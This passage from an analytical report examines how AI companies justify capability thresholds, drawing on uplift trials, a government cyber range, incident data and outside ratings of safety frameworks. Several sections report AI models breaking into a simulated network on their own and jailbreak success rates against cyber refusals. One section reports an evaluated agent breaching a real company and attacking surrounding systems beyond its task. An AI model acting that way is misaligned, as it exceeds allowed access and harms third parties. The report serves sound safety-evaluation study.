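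Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, which protected against picking a favourable result afterwards. But the plan only covered how to decide whether the models had an effect, not how large an effect would put a model over anyone's capability threshold. The 40.4 per cent figure was a forecast, not a threshold. The researchers noted that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful.

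It is tempting to compare the upper limit of 2.62 with Anthropic's 2.8 and conclude that the risk was acceptable. But Anthropic's figure concerned a whole attack, and small gains can multiply over its stages. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely at each of five independent stages, it would raise the chance of completing all five by a factor of

1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8

which is above Anthropic's upper figure. The trial gives no sign that gains do multiply like this, since its estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could not measure help with those stages.

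The trial also could not compare models below a threshold with models above it, because participants could switch freely among models from all three companies. Those models included Opus 4, which Anthropic already treated as possibly past its lower biological threshold. The result is mild evidence that Opus 4 had not passed that threshold, at least for hands-on work.

Written tests have given different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 57 novices answer questions or complete computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The same comparison lists two earlier Anthropic trials, one with 30 experts and one in a laboratory with eight people, and neither found clear uplift.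 A company with an uplift threshold of 2.8 could therefore place similar models above or below it by choosing a different kind of task.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI help for experts matters more and will come earlier than help for novices. If that is right, even a perfect trial with novices would provide little evidence about whether a threshold based on novices is in the right place. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for helping trained biologists make known weapons.

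### Why a finished trial describes an old model

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight-week laboratory trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Novices had probably also become better at using models by that time.

Smaller laboratory studies are slow too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done such work. The group with AI tended to do better, but ten people were too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers warned that these studies can take months to plan and run. Written trials can be finished before a release, but they don't test the physical work that may matter most.

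How quickly a trial goes out of date depends on what it finds. If novices with a 2025 model had succeeded far more often than those without it, that would still be a reason to worry about stronger models in 2026. A finding of little or no uplift applies only to the models in the trial and to weaker ones.

Anthropic had treated the experts' average score on the virology quiz as a cut-off, and its models had passed it before the laboratory trial began. In the trial, novices who used models of that standard were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices who did not. The cut-off was therefore probably too low to indicate serious help with practical work, and improvements in later models do not change that.

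Newer company trials still have these problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether its Beam model helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift". A comparison between two models cannot show that, because both might help a great deal. Reflection did have a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain, which could have shown whether both groups' plans were poor, but the report describes no physical test of the plans. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

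### A contrasting-groups check on a simulated network

In the contrasting-groups method, an exam's passing score should separate candidates whom judges have already called competent from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides something similar for OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold.

The institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the results on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into on its own. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in its earlier ranges,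 the institute did not plant a weak route for models to find.

OpenAI had rated two of the three models in the test Critical and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | None | None |

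This is the cleanest separation any outside test of a capability threshold has produced so far. OpenAI did not design the range, and it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before the institute published its results. The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra is less independent, because the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI published its rating on 17 November.

The range also tested a different part of the definition from OpenAI's own evidence, which mostly concerned unknown flaws. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an article on a news site, explains that the institute's result supports the condition about new kinds of attack. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a stronger case for the rating than either does alone.

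But the comparison rests on only three models. If a test ranked three models at random, the one rated High would come last a third of the time. Like extra papers from the same exam candidate, the institute's repeated runs show that a model succeeds reliably, but they don't increase the number of models compared.

The models are also far apart. Suppose the best incompetent candidate in an exam scores 40 and the worst competent one scores 80. Every passing score from 41 to 80 separates the groups perfectly, so the results give no reason to prefer any one of them. Similarly, OpenAI could have set its Critical threshold just above GPT-5.6 Sol or just below GPT-6 Astra, and Zero Energy would have confirmed it equally well. Testing a model near the threshold would be more informative. One possibility is GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper companion to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Sol Critical,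 but the institute did not include it. The institute plans to test models from other companies.

A different test found a much smaller gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual hacking tasks. Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 per cent for Sol. In simulated network attacks, Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time and Sol 94 per cent.

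These results can be consistent with the institute's. If an attack needs 20 steps and a model has an 85 per cent chance at each, its chance of completing the attack is

0.85²⁰ ≈ 4%

A modest difference on single tasks can therefore become an almost total difference over a whole attack. Such a steep rise in the dose-response curve would justify a threshold, but the calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a failed step.

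### What the network left out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice on a live network. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may also be much smaller against a company whose staff respond to an attack. When Irregular tested evasion, Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent.

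A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started like attackers who already had a foothold. This weakens the claim that Astra can break in from outside. It matters less for the comparison between models, provided Sol had the same advantage and still failed. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

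GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less certain than Astra's success. The institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. A company that used the range as an evaluation cut-off would have to fix these conditions in advance, or the same model could fall below the cut-off in one run and above it in a longer one.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and stressed that the results do not describe what the public can do with the models. Switching the safeguards off was the right choice for a capability threshold, which is supposed to describe what a model could do without them.

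The range is weaker evidence on whether serious harm begins at the Critical level. OpenAI's stated concern at that level is that one person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, and Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This suggests that such a catastrophe could still be some way off. But many real organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, poorly defended network. A model could do a lot of damage to such organisations even if it failed every run on the harder Zero Energy range.

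### Incidents and the safeguards that hide them

A licensing board can count complaints against the people it has licensed. The equivalent for AI would be a record of attacks and accidents, sorted by the rating of the model involved, but only a few published cases give enough detail to be useful.

One incident, the Hugging Face breach, happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so a model without that rating could evidently break into a real company.

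The breach does not show that the Critical threshold is too high, because it fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It also depended on the model's tendencies, not just its abilities. In tests that OpenAI based on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while the more capable Astra never did. A threshold based only on ability would wrongly rank Astra as the more dangerous model here.

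Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse points to a second difficulty. According to the Florida radio station WDBO, only one of the cases, a covert campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's newer and more powerful models. Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that their safeguards were therefore less strict. The older models probably account for the other cases because people found them easier to misuse, not because they are more dangerous.

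OpenAI's figures show how strong this effect can be. In its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so 8.5 per cent succeeded with Astra and 41 per cent with Sol. If people made the same number of attempts with each model, successful requests to Astra would have to do nearly five times as much harm on average as those to Sol (41 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 4.8) before Astra had more recorded harm. If they did only three times as much, Astra would appear safer, even though it is the model above the threshold.

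A company could observe the missing outcome by removing its safeguards, but doing so as an experiment would be irresponsible. Anthropic came close to doing it by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who rated its models' answers.

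Even if none of the 50,000 contractors misused it, that would reveal very little about the threshold. By a standard rule for 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about three in 50,000, or 6,000 people among 100 million ordinary users. The contractors had also passed checks by outside vendors, so they were probably less likely than the public to include someone planning an attack.

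### What each design can show

Most of these studies could establish at most one of two things: whether a threshold separates models, and whether it is set at a harmful level of capability.

| Evidence | Does the line separate models? | Is the line at a harmful level? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial | Partly: Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4, but the trial also helped decide their treatment | Only if 2.8 and 5 are the right figures, and if better plans mean more successful attacks |
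| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | No: participants could use any of the models | Could do so with more people and an agreed size of effect |
| AI Security Institute's cyber range | Yes, for three models that are far apart | No: nobody was defending the network |
| Misuse and accidents | No: stronger models have stronger safeguards | Only if harm is visible despite the safeguards |

One trial could answer both questions. Researchers would randomly assign people to use a model just below a threshold, a model just above it, or no model. Before the trial, the company would publish the increase in success it considers unacceptable. This is already practical in cybersecurity. Professional testers could attack a cyber range with each model while a hired security team tried to stop them, and the exercise would take days instead of months. In biology, the trial would have to be several times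 larger than the one in Massachusetts, and both models would probably be obsolete before it ended.

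## How outside assessors have rated the justifications

Anyone can read a safety framework, whereas a trial takes months and requires access to a model without its safeguards. Several outside groups have graded the frameworks. Most of their grades cover everything in a framework, from computer security to whistleblower protection, so a company can do fairly well without explaining any of its thresholds. The assessors' views of the explanations appear only in the separate marks that make up the totals.

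### Sixty-five criteria

The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers also modelled the nine cyberattack scenarios. It scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, rating each against 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

SaferAI scores each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if its framework does not mention the subject, 10 for barely acknowledging it, 25 for a partial treatment and 50 for a decent one with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored three of the four areas (identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, and treating them), and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then checked every score for consistency between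 companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. In risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes risk tolerances and thresholds, OpenAI led with 28 per cent, while Anthropic and xAI each scored 21.

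SaferAI also calculated that a company matching the best mark any company received on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall. It would score only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas, which suggests that companies have less to learn from one another about thresholds than about anything else in the study.

### The marks for justification

SaferAI's example of a proper risk tolerance is a less than 1 per cent chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. No company states anything like this for all its risks, and all twelve scored 0 on the criterion for stating both severity and probability as numbers. Meta scored 75 per cent for describing its tolerance in words, because it lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent.

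Almost all of SaferAI's scores for how companies arrived at their risk tolerance are 0. SaferAI looked for an organised way of getting the public's views and for conditions under which a regulator must have a say. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent for mentioning outside research and information from industry forums, and the other eleven companies received 0. SaferAI also asked companies that accept more risk than the nuclear or aviation industry to justify the difference, but none did.

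Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. The other four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic, scored 25 per cent. OpenAI earned credit for its Critical level of AI self-improvement, at which a generation's progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The criterion does not cover whether a fifth is the right figure. A number makes a threshold easier to test but does not by itself justify it. xAI, for example, sets a limit of one answer in 20 restricted requests but does not tie it to any particular attack.

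The criterion that comes closest to requiring justification covers how companies pair thresholds with safeguards. For full marks, a company must show that the safeguards it adds at each threshold keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. It must also state how confident it is and base its argument on a model of the risk with separate, measurable steps. It may not cite the amount of risk other companies accept in support. Google DeepMind scored 50 per cent. OpenAI, Meta, G42, Amazon and NVIDIA scored 25, and the remaining six, including Anthropic, scored 10 or less.

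Even Google DeepMind's 50 per cent from SaferAI is mostly for justifying the level of security it recommends at each threshold, not the thresholds themselves. For example, the company argues that people with unrestricted access to a model that can speed up AI research could use it to develop still more powerful models. That is a good reason to guard such a model closely, but it does not explain why a slightly weaker model needs less protection, as a justification of the threshold would have to.

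The table sorts the criteria that bear on justification by Kane's three kinds of evidence. The sorting is not SaferAI's.

| Kind of evidence | What SaferAI looked for | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Public or regulatory input into the risk tolerance | Google DeepMind 10%, all others 0% |
| Procedural | A precisely defined method of modelling risks | Meta 50%, Anthropic 25%, all others 10% or less |
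| Procedural | Outside experts' review of the risk models | Anthropic, G42 and xAI 50%; OpenAI, Meta and Amazon 25%; all others 10% or less |
| Internal, in part | Outsiders' repetition of the company's evaluations | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, all others 10% or less |
| External | Reasons for accepting more risk than other industries do | All 0% |
| External | Proof that each threshold and its safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind 50%, five companies 25%, six 10% or less |

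Some of the higher marks are less impressive than they look. Anthropic received 50 per cent for outside review of its risk models, largely because of a passage about audits of its computer security. Its policy did not promise outside review of the risk models behind its weapons or research thresholds.

SaferAI hardly touches internal evidence. Outsiders who repeat an evaluation can show whether the model gets a similar score twice, but none of the 65 criteria covers whether a second group of experts would choose the same threshold or reach the same verdict about a model near it. SaferAI does want precise thresholds that leave little to discretion, which should help. But a company could satisfy that criterion with wording that looks precise and still find, as Anthropic did in November 2026, that "expected" progress can meet a threshold that its newest model does not.

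The marks for justification also have little effect on the totals. Each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within risk analysis and evaluation, setting a tolerance counts for 35 per cent and putting it into practice for 65. The process for choosing the tolerance is a fifth of the first part, and the proof about thresholds and safeguards is a fifth of the second:

0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 1.75%

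0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 3.25%

Together they make up 5 per cent of the total. A company could score nothing on either and still get 95 per cent overall.

### Credit for writing it down

SaferAI acknowledges the main limit of its method, which scores whether a framework contains a commitment but not whether the commitment is a good one. It gives the example of a company that defines its thresholds clearly but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. If Anthropic replaced the undergraduate in its lower weapons threshold with a Nobel laureate, the threshold would be just as clear and earn the same mark for clarity. The study therefore cannot test the policy assumption directly and can only show whether a company has supplied the material that someone else would need to test it.

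Even some of that material falls outside the study, because SaferAI read only the frameworks. Anthropic's figures of 2.8 and 5 for acceptable and significant uplift appeared in reports about its models, so they earned no credit. SaferAI had good reasons for this rule. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a report describes what a company did once, and counting every document would favour large companies, which publish so many. But a company that explained a threshold fully in a report and briefly in its framework would appear to have no explanation.

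The rule also makes it hard to compare the scores with earlier ones. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, also counted other public documents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in the second round, in July 2025, which may be partly because those documents no longer counted. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on the second round, said that a score of 100 per cent meant a company had carried out its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's scale does use the word "implementation", but its researchers could not see what the companies did in practice.

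Reading only the text works much better for spotting changes in it. During the study, Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks, and SaferAI scored the new versions by the same method. Google DeepMind's old version gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI research, while the new one compares the pace with unspecified "historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one without them. xAI dropped its draft thresholds and changed "would" to "may" in several promises. SaferAI found no log explaining these changes and lowered the scores. Comparing the versions shows that outsiders now have less to check, but it cannot show whether the old thresholds were in the right place.

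SaferAI discloses that it contributed to one of the frameworks it rated, that of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers may have marked G42 fairly, but a company advised by its assessor is likely to cover what the assessor looks for. Most of G42's advantage comes from governance, where it scored 38 per cent. Without governance, its average falls to about 20 per cent and it drops to fifth place. It came only sixth in risk analysis and evaluation, so the conflict of interest has little bearing on what the study found about thresholds.

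The study also describes frameworks that some companies have since replaced. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and gave it 50 per cent for its commitment to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The criterion counts for 3.25 per cent of the total, so if the mark fell from 50 to 10 and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would fall by

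0.40 × 3.25 = 1.3 points

That would be enough to put OpenAI in first place. But other things also changed. Anthropic's current policy has a section on outside review of its risk reports, which would probably raise some marks. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the paper is best read as a record of the 2025 frameworks.

### Seven reviewers and a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a panel instead of a checklist. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent it to the reviewers, who gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. Reviewers could weigh the evidence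 as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no thresholds to assess, their grades cannot reflect the quality of thresholds.

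The reviewers' main complaint about thresholds was that they are rarely quantitative, so the public cannot tell what evidence would lead a company to add safeguards. They described Anthropic's framework as the most detailed, but the institute still recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". It wanted OpenAI's thresholds to be measurable and externally enforceable. One criticism of Meta was that it had not disclosed some thresholds. According to the institute's evidence, Meta's newer framework, from April 2026, uses scores on hacking challenges to classify cyber risk but gives no comparable figures for chemical and biological weapons.

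"Risk-tied" is the important part of the advice to Anthropic. If Anthropic set its lower weapons threshold at the point where a model triples novices' scores on a test, the threshold would be quantitative. It would be tied to risk only if Anthropic also explained how much more likely an attack becomes when scores triple, and why that increase is the most it will accept. In their published comments, assessors write much more about the lack of numbers than about the reasons needed to support them.

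In risk assessment, the reviewers also found external evidence missing. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Evidence collection ended in June, so the index does not cover METR's later work on Anthropic's pace of research or the outside assessors that OpenAI brought in that November.

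Reviewers were harsher about what companies do when a model reaches a threshold than about where companies set the threshold. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for similar retreats, which often included conditions that depend on what competitors do.

Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework went up. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each. The reviewers may have thought that Anthropic's new risk reports and outside reviews outweighed the weaker promise. But Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, had also joined the panel between editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the existing reviewers changed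 their minds or the new member raised the average.

The overall grades illustrate a familiar problem with cut scores. OpenAI's average across the six areas fell from 2.31 in the winter to 2.28 in the summer. A C+ begins at 2.3, so the index's table lowered OpenAI to a C and marked the change with a downward arrow. (The text of the same edition still gives it a C+.) Suppose four reviewers graded each area. If one of them lowered one grade by a full letter, the overall average would fall by

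1 ÷ (4 × 6) ≈ 0.04

which is more than the whole change. The fall is real arithmetic, but it is too small to show that OpenAI became less safe. The overall grade also includes matters unrelated to thresholds, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The grade for safety frameworks is therefore more useful here, although it too combines thresholds with security and governance.

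### How far the raters agree

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rated five companies with published frameworks.

| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: risk analysis and evaluation | Future of Life Institute: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

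The overall rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs of companies, differing only on Meta and Google DeepMind. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least this well about 4 per cent of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

A better explanation for the agreement is that SaferAI and the institute worked from much of the same material. The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own ratings. The institute's reviewers did all their own grading, but if they and SaferAI had both overlooked an important part of a framework, their agreement would not reveal it.

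SaferAI and the institute also agree less when thresholds are considered separately. In SaferAI's scores for risk analysis and evaluation, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI tie. Those scores match the institute's ranking for four pairs of companies, contradict it for three and are tied for three. The comparison is rough because the institute did not publish a separate grade for this area. Both raters put Anthropic first overall, but SaferAI's scores do not support the conclusion that it justifies its thresholds best.

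The raters disagree partly because they rated different documents. The institute rated version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while SaferAI had rated version 2.2. The institute also counted the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties. SaferAI left it out because it considered the main policy more comprehensive. Whether Anthropic has a cyberattack threshold depends on which document a rater treats as its framework. The compliance document has two levels for cyberattacks, one for meaningful assistance and one for completely autonomous operations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy has none.

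AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, differs much more sharply from SaferAI's ratings. It gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent overall and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 21. Stein-Perlman rates what companies do to avert catastrophe, including their safety research, where Google DeepMind has a long record. SaferAI rates written commitments, in which Meta describes specific attack scenarios and promises to look for new risks after release, while Google DeepMind often writes that it "may" do something.

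Both scores for Meta could be right, since a company can do well on its written policy and poorly in practice. But neither total measures whether Meta's thresholds are well placed. Meta could write excellent scenarios and set the threshold at the wrong point in each, or do little safety research and still happen to choose the right point.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is fragile as well. From the rounded scores for the four areas, it comes to about 0.75 of a point. Moving Google DeepMind up one step, from 50 to 75 per cent, on the criterion about thresholds and safeguards would add

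0.25 × 3.25 ≈ 0.8 points

and probably reverse the order. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about steps like this one. Its final scores are the product of discussion, so they cannot show how often its researchers disagreed before they talked.

### A rubric that asks for evidence

An older proposal addresses justification more directly than either set of ratings. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written when only four companies had published frameworks, proposes grades from A to F and seven criteria with 21 indicators in total. The first criterion, credibility, is how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. It covers the evidence for a company's main choices, including its thresholds.

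Alaga and colleagues would have graders judge credibility by whether a clear causal path leads from the company's choices to acceptable risk, whether experiments or relevant cases support that path, and whether specialists find it believable. They gave specialist opinion less weight because experts may share a bias.

Under the rubric, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would probably deserve a C or a D on credibility. The policy gives a causal path, based on the scarcity of expertise, but no experiments, cases or count of specialists who agree. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which also comes with a reason but no estimates, would get about the same grade. These grades are one reader's guesses. The rubric itself comes only with sample grades for five invented frameworks, to illustrate a finished table.

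The rubric has weaknesses too. Graders give the whole framework one grade for credibility, so good evidence about safeguards could hide a lack of evidence about thresholds. They could avoid this by grading each threshold separately. Alaga and colleagues also acknowledged that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell six levels apart, and that the rubric does not weight the criteria even though some matter more than others.

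They suggested three ways to apply it, and each would produce a different kind of evidence about the grades themselves. In a survey, more than 20 independent experts would ideally grade each framework without conferring, and the organisers would publish how much the grades varied. If 20 experts' grades had a standard deviation of one letter, the standard error of the average would be

1 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.22 of a letter

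and a reader would know not to make much of a gap smaller than about half a letter. Neither SaferAI's scores nor the institute's come with a figure like this.

In a Delphi study, experts grade the framework, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then grade again. This lets them correct misunderstandings, but they may follow the best-known expert instead of the best argument. In an audit, a smaller group would see confidential documents and interview staff. Only an audit could show whether a company had good reasons for a threshold but chose not to publish them. The three methods could also be combined, with a survey of the public text before an audit and another after it. A large rise in the grades would mean that the company had better reasons than it had shown.

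### Comparison without scores

METR's comparison of safety frameworks does not grade them. It describes elements that many of them share, such as when companies test their models, how they plan to hold themselves to account and how they update their policies, and quotes the companies' wording. It also notes that the policies still differ in substance, for example in the attention NVIDIA and Cohere pay to risks in particular fields of use.

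This avoids the false precision of a score like 34 per cent. A reader can compare two thresholds directly and decide which is clearer. But METR does not say which is better supported, and nine companies having capability thresholds is not evidence that any of them is set at the right level. METR is also not a detached observer, since it introduced the idea of such frameworks.

GovAI's account of Anthropic's rewritten policy is also an analysis, not a rating. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports went further than any of the ratings because METR saw confidential evidence. But METR judged Anthropic's models and their risks, not whether a doubling in the pace of research was the right threshold.

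### Does a young field excuse low scores?

In the companies' defence, SaferAI says that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and that its own criteria describe an ideal no AI company could be expected to meet yet. On this view, Anthropic's 34 per cent reflects the state of the science more than carelessness. Anthropic made a related point when it replaced its policy in February 2026, writing that two years of use had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. If a company had committed to precise numbers in 2023, it might have spent those years defending bad ones.

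This excuse is better for some criteria than for others. SaferAI distinguishes practices that exist elsewhere but that AI companies have not adopted from practices that nobody has invented yet. The missing governance practices seem to be mostly of the first kind. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and copying the best AI companies would raise the typical governance score from 20 to 75 per cent. For risk analysis and evaluation, copying them would raise the typical score only from 17 to 39 per cent.

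Companies therefore have a fairly strong defence for leaving out the numbers. Nobody can reliably calculate how much a given model raises the chance of a biological attack, so a company that scores 0 for proving that its thresholds keep that chance within a limit had no established method to use. SaferAI could reasonably give more credit to a company that tried to estimate the increase, published a wide range and admitted that it might be wrong.

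The youth of the field explains the missing probabilities much better than it explains the near-universal scores of 0 on the criteria about the process behind a risk tolerance. Asking outsiders how much risk they would accept, and recording their answers, requires no new science, and regulators in other industries already do it. An AI company could also compare its tolerance with those regulators' tolerances and explain the difference in a few paragraphs, even if its own figure were very uncertain.

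SaferAI suggests that a framework's purpose also matters. If it mainly helps a company learn, vague thresholds that change every few months may do little damage, and may even be better than precise ones that staff no longer believe in. If it is meant to let regulators and the public hold the company to account, they need to know what would count as breaking it. SaferAI found that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. California's law relies on accountability, since it allows fines for companies that fail to follow their own published frameworks. That gives companies a reason to write less down, because a vague threshold is harder to break than a clear one. Ratings that reward clear commitments encourage companies to be more specific, but a low score brings only some embarrassment, while fines can reach $1 million per violation.
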